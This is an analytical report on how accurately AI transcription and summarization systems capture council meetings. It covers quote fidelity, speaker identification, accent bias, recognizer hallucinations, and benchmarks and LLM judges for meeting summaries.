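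People can also get the gist of a conversation wrong. Ulric Neisser showed this in *John Dean's Memory* (1981), a study of the White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate cover-up in 1973. Dean described his conversations with President Nixon in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. Nixon turned out to have recorded the conversations, so Neisser could compare Dean's account of a September 1972 meeting with the transcript. He found that Nixon had made almost none of the remarks Dean attributed to him. Dean was still right about the larger point, that Nixon knew of the cover-up.

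A clerk taking minutes is in a better position than Dean because the notes are made during the meeting. But the clerk has to listen to the next sentence while writing down the last, and judging by Sachs's evidence, the exact wording of anything not yet on paper is mostly forgotten within half a minute. A clerk who later fills the gap and adds quotation marks is presenting a paraphrase as a quotation. Clerks can avoid this by quoting only what they wrote down at the time or have since checked against the recording, and by asking for motions in writing.

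Sachs's results are more reassuring for ordinary discussion minutes, which need only the meaning. They are less reassuring for hedges, because the changes of meaning in her experiment included swapping who had sent a letter to whom, which is much easier to notice than a change from "could worsen" to "will worsen".

### AI assistants and the news

A language model can misquote a transcript even though, unlike a person quoting from memory, it has the exact wording available the whole time. It normally generates a quotation word by word, like the rest of its text, so it can substitute a likely phrase for the actual one.

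In research published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 13 percent of the quotes that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the cited article.

The BBC then ran a larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, and 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 included a direct quote. The journalists checked whether the quotes matched the cited source and belonged to the person named. They found significant problems in 12 percent of the answers with quotes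 and lesser problems in another 28 percent.

| Assistant | Answers with direct quotes | Significant problems with quotes | Lesser problems with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% |

Some quotes appeared to be invented. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity supplied one quotation from their union and another from the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also changed a real quote from the union's leader, replacing "savage pay cuts" with "drastic pay reductions". In another case, ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the phrase to his economy minister.

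The 13 and 12 percent figures aren't directly comparable because the BBC counted quotes and the EBU counted answers. The three bad quotes about the Birmingham strike would count three times by the BBC's method and once by the EBU's. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds, but that comparison doesn't separate out quotations.

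Neither rate applies to meeting summaries, because the assistants had to search the web, choose articles and combine them, and each step adds errors that a summarizer with a single transcript can't make. ChatGPT, for example, quoted Canada's then prime minister, Justin Trudeau, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when he actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do". The Canadian broadcaster that checked the answer thought the error probably came from other news outlets, which had put the word "stupid" next to "trade war" in their reports. But a summary of a hearing can also contain an invented, altered or wrongly attributed quote.

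The answers also date from May and June 2025, and the models that produced them are now old. The study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. When the EBU called for stronger rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

### Quoting from a document the model has been given

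Tests in which a model receives a text and must quote from it are much closer to meeting summaries. Researchers who analyze interviews have run several, because they need quotations to illustrate their findings. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) responds to an earlier report which implied that all of a model's quotes were fabricated. It describes a check of 21 quotes, sampled from the 273 that a model had extracted from interviews with parents and practitioners. All 21 were in the data. In some cases the model had shortened a quote with an ellipsis, much as a human author might.

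Results were worse in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), which had several models extract parents' concerns, each with a quote meant to be in the parent's own words. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted word for word 95.0 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 94.4 percent, but GPT-5.4 did so only 46.9 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 40.6 percent. Human experts who did the same task got all 17 of their quotes word for word. The test used only ten interviews, and the instructions asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words without explicitly requiring verbatim quotes. The low scores may therefore partly reflect models tidying up speech, as Hansard's reporters do.

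Explicit instructions to quote exactly seem to help a great deal. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quote, allowing for small differences in formatting. Every quote from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, as did 97.4 percent of those from GPT-5.4, which had done so badly on the interviews. Three smaller models had pass rates between 66 and 79 percent. Guidelines are tidier than speech, and the two tests differ in language and task, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4's two results.

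These rates suggest that a council should get very few altered direct quotations in its meeting summaries if it uses a strong model and firmly instructs it to copy them. It shouldn't assume the same of the cheapest tool on offer.

### Matching quotes against the transcript

The simplest safeguard is a program that searches the transcript for the words between quotation marks, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. This doesn't require another AI model. If the program finds no match, a person checks the quote, since a failed match is not always an error. In the interview test, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rose to 59.4 percent once the researchers ignored punctuation.

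This check would catch most invented and reworded quotations, and it takes almost no effort. I see no good reason for a publisher to skip it.

A check that only matches a quote's words against the transcript can miss a change in meaning. Suppose Councilor Brandt tells the Mill Lane hearing, "I will vote for the rezoning only if the developer builds the basin first." A summary that quotes Brandt as saying "I will vote for the rezoning" passes, because those six words are in the transcript in that order. Allowing ellipses makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues' check allowed one in the middle of a quote, and under such a rule the engineer's "we have not modeled it" could become "we have ... modeled it" and still pass.

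A plain search also doesn't check who was speaking, so the misattributed "balanced and fair" would pass. The program can search only the named speaker's segments, but then it depends on the speaker labels being right. Even correct labels don't help when speakers repeat their opponents' words to disagree with them.

A quote can match the transcript exactly and still be wrong if the transcript is wrong. In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to extract quotes from workshop discussions among stroke patients, clinicians and engineers, and checked every quote word for word. But software had already transcribed the recordings and translated them from Spanish to English, so a perfect match showed only that the quote agreed with the translated text. The researchers sensibly had a Spanish speaker check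 the translation of one group's discussion.

Most of a summary contains no quotations to match against the source. A publisher could require a supporting quote for every line, as Zhang and colleagues did with their medical answers. In their results, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. When a quote didn't fully support a claim, it was usually because the claim contained a detail that the quote lacked. For instance, one answer advised starting low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote included only the recommendation to take aspirin, not the week.

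The other claims may still have been true. When the researchers had a model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 percent. The main problem was that the original quotes were too short. But for a resident checking a summary, a quote that supports only half of a sentence may be worse than no quote, because it makes the other half look checked too.

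A person or a model can also pick the right quote and misread it. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) describes cases in which a model and a human analyst selected the same passages from interviews about health care, but the model often overgeneralized what they meant. Printing the sentences on either side of each quote would let readers catch some of these errors, and would restore Brandt's condition. It would not reveal Councilor Okafor's opposition, which the second Mill Lane summary left out entirely. A matching program would miss that omission too, because it can only check the quotes it is given.

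## Errors in transcription and speaker identification

Software has many chances to make mistakes when it transcribes a long hearing. The ten-hour New York City Council hearing in BetaNYC's archive has 830 turns, averaging about 43 seconds each, so the software had to detect a change of speaker more than 800 times and match each turn to one of 106 people. At 150 words a minute, ten hours of speech is about 90,000 words, and a recognizer with a word error rate of 5 percent would make about 4,500 errors. BetaNYC advises checking the video before quoting anyone. That is easy for one quotation, but someone who wants a summary of the whole hearing is unlikely to check every sentence.

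### What goes wrong in a council chamber

Recognizers work best when one person speaks clearly into a nearby microphone. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested commercial systems on 129 real office meetings, using the sound from a single device in the room. ElevenLabs had the lowest word error rate, at 30 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had 39 percent. With added background noise, the rates rose to 36 and 47 percent. People talked over each other for about 30 percent of the speech in these meetings, probably far more than at a hearing with a firm chair, so a council should expect better results. (The researchers worked for Foyer, whose own system was also in the comparison.)

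When two people talk at once, speech recognizers tend to transcribe only one of them. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a model that deleted close to 40 percent of the words in overlapping speech and recovered only about 18 percent of what the second speaker said. Overlap made up 3.2 percent of the meeting audio, so even a large improvement there would have cut the word error rate for whole meetings by less than a hundredth. If a resident objects while the chair is still talking, the transcript can omit the objection with almost no effect on the error rate. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) found that another system, VibeVoice, also often transcribed only the dominant speaker and left out short responses from everyone else.

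Overlapping speech also causes much of the error in diarization. Engineers calculate the error rate by adding up the speech that the software missed, detected when nobody was talking, or attributed to the wrong person, then dividing by the total speaking time. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) reports an error rate of 13.7 percent for one system on recorded meetings. Missed overlapping speech accounts for about 6.8 percentage points of that and confusion between speakers for only 2 to 2.5.

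Recording with several microphones greatly reduces errors on overlapping speech. *Spatio-spectral diarization of meetings by combining TDOA-based segmentation and speaker embedding-based clustering* (2025) used several microphones placed around a room and had an error rate of 4.2 percent on overlapping speech, close to its overall rate of 3.8 percent. It gives a rate of 25 to 30 percent on overlaps for systems with a single microphone. Many council chambers already have a microphone at every seat, but the posted video normally mixes them into one soundtrack. A council that makes its own transcripts could keep the channels separate, which would probably help more than switching to a slightly better speech recognizer.

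The best figures from real council chambers come from Liu and colleagues, whose assistants marked every change of speaker in seven complete meetings. The software's error rate was 7.6 percent overall, but 17 to 22 percent in the noisier subcommittee recordings from Brockton, Massachusetts. In a ten-hour hearing, the overall rate would affect about 46 minutes of speech, and the Brockton rate about two hours. The researchers also discarded segments shorter than half a second, since most were coughs, microphone noise or crosstalk. This filter makes sense for measuring who holds the floor, but a transcription service that used it could lose votes, because a spoken "aye" or "no" can be just as short.

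Many speaker errors are small. Citymeetings.nyc's *Calling up the next panel of speakers* (2024) shows the chair of a New York hearing telling witnesses to "make sure your mics" and attributes the rest of the sentence, "are on", to a witness named Sharon Brown. The chair almost certainly said the whole sentence. The error is harmless here, but in the middle of an argument it could attribute the second half of a council member's opinion to a witness.

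Automatic transcription also tends to get local names wrong. Curnow (2023), in *AI fails to comprehend Buller councillors*, compared YouTube's automatic captions of a New Zealand council meeting with what the councillors had said. The place name Inangahua became "Uncle Whoa", a "resolution of council" became a "resolution of cattle", and "nominated" became "dominated". The captions are old, and newer software probably does better. Readers can easily spot an error like "resolution of cattle", but a wrong surname or dollar amount is more dangerous because it looks as plausible as the right one. Misspelled names of people, organizations and places are the most common errors on citymeetings.nyc, whose operator doesn't correct every transcript by hand because that would be too much work for one person.

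### What a low error rate can hide

Suppose three speech recognizers transcribe the 10,000-word Mill Lane hearing, and each makes one kind of mistake. Councilor Okafor says, "I cannot support this rezoning because the site floods."

| Transcript | Mistake | Word error rate | Rate with speakers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drops 500 filler words such as "well" and "so" | 5% | 5% |
| B | Drops the "not" from the engineer's "we have not modeled it" | 0.01% | 0.01% |
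| C | Puts Okafor's nine-word sentence in Councilor Brandt's turn | 0% | 0.18% |

The stricter measure in the last column compares each speaker's words separately and adds up the errors. In transcript C, nine words are missing from Okafor's speech and nine extra words appear in Brandt's, which makes 18 errors in 10,000 words. Transcript A is by far the worst by both measures, but a summary based on it would probably be fine. A summary based on C could report that Brandt opposes the rezoning, and might not mention Okafor.

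Even the stricter measure does not check whether speakers are named correctly. It pairs the software's anonymous labels with the real speakers in whichever way gives the lowest error. If a later step attributed all of Brandt's remarks to Okafor and all of Okafor's to Brandt, the score would not change.

Counting speakers makes a large difference in practice. In the office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used, ElevenLabs and Deepgram had nearly equal word error rates, 30 and 32 percent. With speakers counted, ElevenLabs rose only to 34 percent and Deepgram to 55 percent. A buyer who compared only word error rates would have thought them about equally good. (Deepgram also supplies the transcripts for citymeetings.nyc, though perhaps with a different version of its software.)

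The same researchers tested whether software could recognize people from one meeting to the next, which matters for a council whose members appear every month. They passed each company's output through a voice-matching service. The 129 meetings included 12 people in total, but the service counted 14 using AssemblyAI's output and 71 using OpenAI's.

### OSynth: what context adds

Researchers often don't know for certain who took on which task in a real meeting, since the participants themselves may disagree. Porada and colleagues avoided this problem in OSynth by inventing the meetings. A language model generated 160 fictional organizations, each with staff, projects, decisions and unfinished tasks, then wrote meeting scripts, emails and slides based on those facts. Speech software turned the scripts into 570 hours of audio. The researchers could then check a system's output exactly against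 the underlying facts.

They tested two sets of commercial models, one from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini family, on 238 of the meetings with three levels of context. The first level included only the audio. The second added the system's own transcripts and summaries of earlier meetings. The third added a voice sample and name for each participant, along with slides, emails and agendas.

| System and context | Word error rate | Numbers and dates recovered | Same name for a person across meetings | Tasks assigned to the right person |
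|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, audio only | 16.2% | 68.0% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI, with its earlier output | 15.5% | 69.5% | 21.9% | 50.4% |
| OpenAI, with voices and documents | 14.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| Gemini, audio only | 9.9% | 96.0% | 26.5% | 6.9% |
| Gemini, with its earlier output | 9.9% | 96.3% | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini, with voices and documents | 9.5% | 97.5% | 34.9% | 63.0% |

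The last column can't be used to compare OpenAI's system with Gemini because the researchers gave OpenAI's system partial credit for part of a name but required an exact match from Gemini. It does show how much each system gained from context. The share of tasks assigned to the right person rose by 20 points for OpenAI and 56 for Gemini, while word error rates fell so little that the difference could be chance. In one case, OpenAI's system assigned a task to "Bevan" when given only the audio and to "Devin" when given its earlier output. It produced the right name, Devon Ashby, only at the third level.

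A system's own earlier output hardly helped it identify speakers, probably because a wrong name from an earlier meeting is no use in identifying someone at a later one.

The researchers ran OpenAI's system on a smaller set of 50 meetings to separate the effects of voice samples and documents. It assigned 52.4 percent of tasks correctly with neither, 69.8 percent with voice samples, 75.2 percent with documents and 79.2 percent with both. For numbers and dates, nearly all of the gain came from documents, and voice samples alone gave no improvement. This is encouraging for councils, which already have agendas, staff reports and member lists and can supply them without collecting voice samples.

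Both systems got roughly a third of the tasks wrong on the main test, even with full context. A council summary with the same error rate would often name the wrong department for a promised report.

The results come from researchers at Otter.ai, which sells meeting transcription and stands to gain if customers connect their calendars and documents. The meetings are simulated business meetings that average 16 minutes, with no public comment period or disputes over procedure. Human raters shown an OSynth excerpt beside a real one identified the fake only 56 percent of the time, but they were judging text, not audio. The audio has limited overlapping speech and sounds slightly read aloud, and the researchers warn against treating its error rates as estimates for real recordings. Vispute and colleagues measured a 39 percent error rate for a closely related OpenAI model in real offices, which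 suggests how large the difference can be.

Porada and colleagues also tried Gemini on eight real meetings, with less context because there were no emails or voice samples. An LLM judge's average score for faithfulness rose from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5. The increase is in the expected direction, but eight meetings are too few to prove much.

### Members and residents

These results suggest that software will identify council members more accurately than it identifies residents, though this is an inference because OSynth includes no residents. A council could record a voice sample from each member once and use it for years, but it could hardly do so for somebody who speaks for two minutes at one meeting.

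Members are easier to identify than residents, even without voice samples. The prompt voberoi wrote for citymeetings.nyc gives the language model a correctly spelled list of every council member. In one transcript in the prompt, a witness greets "chair nurse", and the list makes it easy to work out that this is Council Member Sandy Nurse. The model has no such list for the public, so it must find a resident's name in the transcript, where the speech recognizer may have transcribed it incorrectly. If it can't find the name, it must put "UNKNOWN".

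Work by Liu and colleagues offers some indirect support for the inference. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label speakers in audio clips as officials or members of the public. Their published accuracy figures imply that it mislabeled about 22 percent of the public as officials, but only about 6 percent of officials as members of the public. The model is now old, and the task was simpler than naming people. Still, a summary that made the same mistake would present a resident's complaint as an official's view.

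Residents, unlike members, usually state their names when they reach the microphone. In a council that insists on this, the gap in how accurately software identifies the two groups may be small. It is likely to be larger for people who speak from their seats or forget to introduce themselves. Many councils ask speakers to sign up in advance, and giving the software that list would be an easy way to narrow the gap.

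### Accents and dialects

Speech recognizers also make more errors with some speakers than with others. The best-known evidence is *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) recounts that the study tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances and found roughly twice the word error rate for speakers of African American English. The gap was just as large when speakers used identical phrases, so the errors came mostly from pronunciation rather than unfamiliar wording.

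Those systems are long out of date, but newer ones still make more errors on some accents than on others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with whichever accent had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again with the newest models. On one set, the error rate for the worst-recognized accent jumped by 65 points from one model to the next.

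Choosing the worst-transcribed accent in each set overstates the gap for a typical speaker. Most of the accents belong to people who speak English as a second language, so the results do not show whether the racial gap found in 2020 has closed.

Mojarad and Tang studied how two regular features of African American English affect transcription errors, using 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. The features were leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Leaving out the verb had the larger effect on the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the word they were in. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, with no sign that one made the other worse.

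Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors linked to either feature. A council could therefore upgrade its software and get fewer errors overall, but still have less accurate transcripts for some residents than for others. Two of the five models in the study have an older design, so the sizes of the effects may differ in the latest commercial services.

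Average error rates understate how much these errors matter in public comment. The public speakers in the California meetings Martin and Venugopal studied were already whiter than registered voters. If speech recognizers also garble more of what nonwhite speakers say, summaries will be based on even less of their testimony.

### Sentences nobody spoke

The errors described so far start from something a person said, but recognizers also invent text. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the researchers ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recognizer. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these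 inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers who made long pauses.

Pauses matter because Whisper often produces text when there is no speech to transcribe. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sounds without speech. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of these clips, often stock phrases like those in subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of sounds and found that Whisper produced text for 86.88 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity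 cut this to 27.33 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

Council recordings often include long stretches without speech, such as the wait before the meeting starts or a recess. Cutting these out before transcription is simple and should prevent many of the cases in which the software invents text.

Speech recognizers can add words that nobody said, even while someone is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark any words in seven recognizers' transcripts that had no counterpart in the audio. Depending on the recognizer, 21 to 44 percent of the clips had at least one such addition. The researchers chose clips on which the recognizers' transcripts differed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Most of the additions were a few short phrases, such as "thank you", "okay" and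 "yes". During a roll call, an added "yes" could be recorded as a vote.

How often speech recognizers invent text in everyday use depends heavily on sound quality. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found few inventions in speeches from the European Parliament, but rates of up to 20 percent in noisier telephone calls. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that four recent recognizers each invented text in 0.014 percent of samples on standard English tests, or about one in 7,000. A member speaking into a good microphone is probably close to the low end of that range, while a resident who phones in on a bad line could be much nearer the high end.

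Software is not yet good at detecting this invented text. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5 percent of the affected clips, and nearly half of the clips it flagged had no invented text. Word error rate was also a poor guide, because some transcripts with invented text had rates as low as 6.25 percent.

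## Benchmarks of meeting summaries and the reliability of their scores

A language model can write an unfaithful summary even from a perfect transcript. Researchers study this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of transcripts that several models summarize for comparison. They score a summary by comparing it with a human-written one, by having people mark its errors, or by asking an LLM to judge it. These methods often disagree, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

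### What the test sets compare summaries with

*MeetingBank* (Hu, Ganter and colleagues, 2023) is the main benchmark for American city councils. It contains 1,366 meetings, with 3,579 hours of video, from Seattle, Denver, Boston, Long Beach, Alameda and King County. The average meeting lasted 2.6 hours, and its transcript was too long for many models of the time, so the researchers cut the meetings into 6,892 segments, each about one bill or agenda item. The reference summary for each segment is the short description of the item in the council's own records.

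Using existing descriptions as reference summaries avoided the need to write thousands of new ones, but the descriptions cover the items before the council, not the discussion. In one example from Long Beach, the council considers buying workers' compensation insurance. A member asks for a staff report, and the city's risk manager explains that the premium has gone up by about 6.6 percent because the payroll has grown. The reference summary gives the broker, the insurer, the maximum premium and the policy dates, but leaves out the member's request and the risk manager's explanation.

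If the Mill Lane hearing were in MeetingBank, its reference summary would probably be one sentence about the rezoning. A summary that reported Councilor Okafor's opposition would then tend to score lower than one that left it out, because the extra words would match nothing in the reference.

ROUGE, the most common automatic score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When Hu and colleagues counted single words, the best model they had trained on MeetingBank's own examples scored 70 out of 100, while GPT-3, given only a short instruction, scored 36. They also had people watch the video of 200 segments and rate summaries from seven systems on a five-point scale. GPT-3 came first, averaging 4.21, and the model with the best ROUGE score came third with 3.65. Much of GPT-3's lead came from its fluent writing, since it scored 3.74 for covering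 the main points and 3.82 for accuracy, barely ahead of the runner-up.

The trained models had apparently learned how each city's clerks write. When the researchers removed a city's meetings from one model's training data, the model's score for two-word phrases on that city fell by 12 to 43 points. A high ROUGE score on MeetingBank therefore reflects how well a summary matches the style of the records more than how well it reports the debate.

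Other collections have references closer to the discussion. ELITR covers 120 English and 59 Czech project meetings, with minutes by participants and trained annotators. AutoMin, a series of shared tasks in which research teams generate minutes from the same transcripts, uses material from ELITR and also includes European Parliament sessions. *QMSum* (2021) combines business and academic meetings with 25 committee meetings of the Welsh Parliament and 11 of the Parliament of Canada. *CitiLink-Summ* (2026) covers Portuguese municipalities, but its summaries condense written minutes, so it can't reveal anything the clerk left out.

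### Errors that people find

In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), professional linguistic annotators checked every summary sentence against the transcript rather than a reference summary. The study used 50 excerpts from MeetingBank and 50 from NPR and CNN interviews, each 800 to 1,200 words long. Five models summarized three topics from each excerpt, producing 1,479 usable summaries with 3,966 sentences.

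On the main topics of the council excerpts, the five models made an error in 14.4 percent of sentences on average, and 30.4 percent of their summaries had at least one. The best model, GPT-3.5, had errors in 4.4 percent of sentences and 10.9 percent of summaries. Its error rates were about twice as high on the main topics of the interviews and on council topics that the speakers had barely discussed. The other four models often added information of their own when asked about these minor topics.

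Those models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date. The gap between the rate for sentences and the rate for summaries still matters because it grows with the length of the summary. TofuEval's summaries averaged fewer than three sentences. If a model gets 4.4 percent of sentences wrong and the errors occur independently, a ten-sentence summary has a 36 percent chance of containing at least one error. The rate per sentence would have to be about 1 percent for nine in ten such summaries to be free of errors.

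The excerpts were also short. At a normal speaking pace, 1,200 words take about eight minutes, while a hearing can last for hours. The annotators judged each sentence separately and didn't mark errors that span several sentences. They would have found nothing wrong with the second Mill Lane summary, which misleads only by omission. (They did rate completeness, but separately from the error count.)

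The 200 summaries that Kirstein and colleagues annotated are a better test of omission because they cover whole meetings, which average about 9,000 words. The annotators looked for nine types of error: total omission, partial omission, hallucination, coreference errors (such as crediting a statement to the wrong participant), structure errors (which misrepresent the order or logic of the discussion), irrelevance, redundancy, incoherence and poor language.

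The most common problem was omission, with a key topic entirely missing from 81 percent of the summaries. Hallucinations appeared in 62 percent and coreference errors in 19 percent. The researchers built the collection to test error detectors, using GPT-3.5, the small model Phi-3 mini and three older summarizers to produce the summaries. These shares therefore do not estimate how often a current product fails. Only 24 of the 200 summaries covered parliamentary committees.

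A meeting summary also has to turn speech full of "I" and "you" into a third-person account. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines several types of error that can occur in this step. It illustrates them with a chat in which a person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe and says the one it finds sounds "very yummy". One type of error, speaker misattribution, occurs if the summary says the assistant called the recipe yummy.

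Viewpoint distortion is presenting a speaker's claim as fact. In the same chat, the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and a summary that says "the assistant began looking up a recipe" contains this error because the transcript shows only that the assistant said so. At Mill Lane, "Doyle said water came into his basement twice last spring" would be faithful, but "water came into Doyle's basement twice last spring" would be a viewpoint distortion even if true. TofuEval has a similar category for opinions stated as facts. Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion a subjective error that is acceptable when little is at stake. It is much more serious in a summary of a public hearing, where people dispute each other's claims and the summary could appear to settle the dispute.

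Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 chats, and trained annotators marked the errors. The annotators found viewpoint distortion in 20.8 percent of the summaries. In 29.7 percent, the model skipped at least one speaking turn entirely, most often in the middle of the conversation. At 70.3 percent, the share with at least one hallucination was higher, but the researchers defined hallucination broadly to include swapped words and explanations the model added.

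Each of these chats had only two speakers, a person and an AI assistant, while the median council meeting in Martin and Venugopal's California data has 29 speakers. The rates therefore don't apply to council meetings. A model can probably confuse two residents who both object to a project more easily than it can confuse a customer with an assistant.

### What automatic scores and judges can detect

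People take a long time to mark errors, so researchers would like software to do it, but the older automatic scores are too unreliable. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of these scores with errors that people had marked in 35 summaries from one model. A correlation of −1 would mean that a score always fell when the error was present, and 0 would mean no relationship. For ROUGE's single-word score, the correlation was −0.40 for missing information, but only −0.07 for statements credited to the wrong person and +0.05 for hallucinations. In about a third of the pairings of a score with a type of error, the score was either unrelated to the error or went up when it was present.

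Replacing Okafor's name with Brandt's changes only one word, so it barely affects a score that counts words. Scoring each speaker's contribution separately partly avoids this problem.

An LLM judge can check a summary against the transcript. Researchers often grade judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries that the judge catches and the share of sound ones that it passes. A judge that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's balanced accuracy on individual sentences was 90.3 percent for minor topics in the council excerpts, but only 67.5 percent for main topics. They think the gap arose because summaries of minor topics contained more invented material, which is easier to notice than a subtle change to something a speaker said.

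Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check their 200 summaries for one type of error at a time and explain its reasoning. The last column below gives the accuracy of a judge that always gives the more common answer without reading the summary.

| Type of error | GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
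| Total omission | 90.0% | 81% |
| Partial omission | 84.5% | 79% |
| Hallucination | 72.0% | 62% |
| Coreference, including misattribution | 91.5% | 81% |

GPT-4 Turbo beat the simple strategy every time, but by less than its accuracy alone would suggest. It was also too strict, often reporting an omission because it required more detail than the annotators did, and counting "grad student" as a language error.

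GPT-4o judged summaries more accurately when the work was divided into steps. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) had it list possible errors, rate how serious each one was, and then give a score. On a slightly modified version of the same collection, its balanced accuracy rose from 71.0 to 77.6 percent for hallucinations and from 85.3 to 89.0 percent for coreference errors. The extra steps also led it to score minor errors more harshly, so the researchers added a stage in which it learned from the annotators' scores.

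Ramnath and colleagues tested newer judges on their 192 chat summaries, giving each judge a definition and examples of one error at a time. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Added explanation | 72.9% | 73.2% |
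| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Details wrongly linked | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Invented remark | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The results for changed meaning were close to guessing. This category covers exaggeration, questions reported as statements, and other rewordings that alter what the speaker meant. The annotators were fairly strict about such changes, and the researchers suspect that the models tolerated more rewording. But a council clerk would also want to be strict. A judge that missed these changes might accept "will worsen" for "could worsen", which is one reason researchers have developed separate measures of certainty.

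Speaker misattribution was also far from solved, even with only two speakers. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. On this evidence, though, a publisher shouldn't treat a judge's approval as proof that a summary has credited everyone correctly.

### Issues and votes in seven California meetings

Votes are easier to check than debate because they have a definite result. For their study of California councils, Martin and Venugopal had Gemini 3 Flash list the issues in each meeting transcript. For each issue, the model gave a title, a short summary, the start and end times, whether the council voted, and the tally.

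To check the model, a research assistant read the transcripts of seven meetings, about 360 pages in all, and made the same kind of list from the same instructions. A program then matched issues across the two lists, mainly by how much their times overlapped.

| City | Issues listed by the assistant | Issues listed by the model | Matched | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | 35 | 26 | 21 | 14 |
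| Paramount | 15 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Riverside | 13 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Santa Barbara | 15 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Santa Clara | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Turlock | 17 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Victorville | 36 | 32 | 31 | 5 |
| Total | 133 | 131 | 102 | 31 |

The model listed 77 percent of the issues the assistant had listed. It also listed 29 that the assistant had not, but 18 of these came from Santa Barbara, where the recording was split into four files. Martin and Venugopal found all 18 in the other transcripts from that day, so the model hadn't invented them. Excluding Santa Barbara, 90 of the model's 101 issues matched one of the assistant's.

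For 98 of 101 matched issues, the model and the assistant agreed on whether the council had voted. They agreed on the exact tally for 48 of 50 votes. One of the two disagreements was over a planning appeal in Santa Barbara. The model recorded a 4–3 vote, and the city's official minutes show that it was right.

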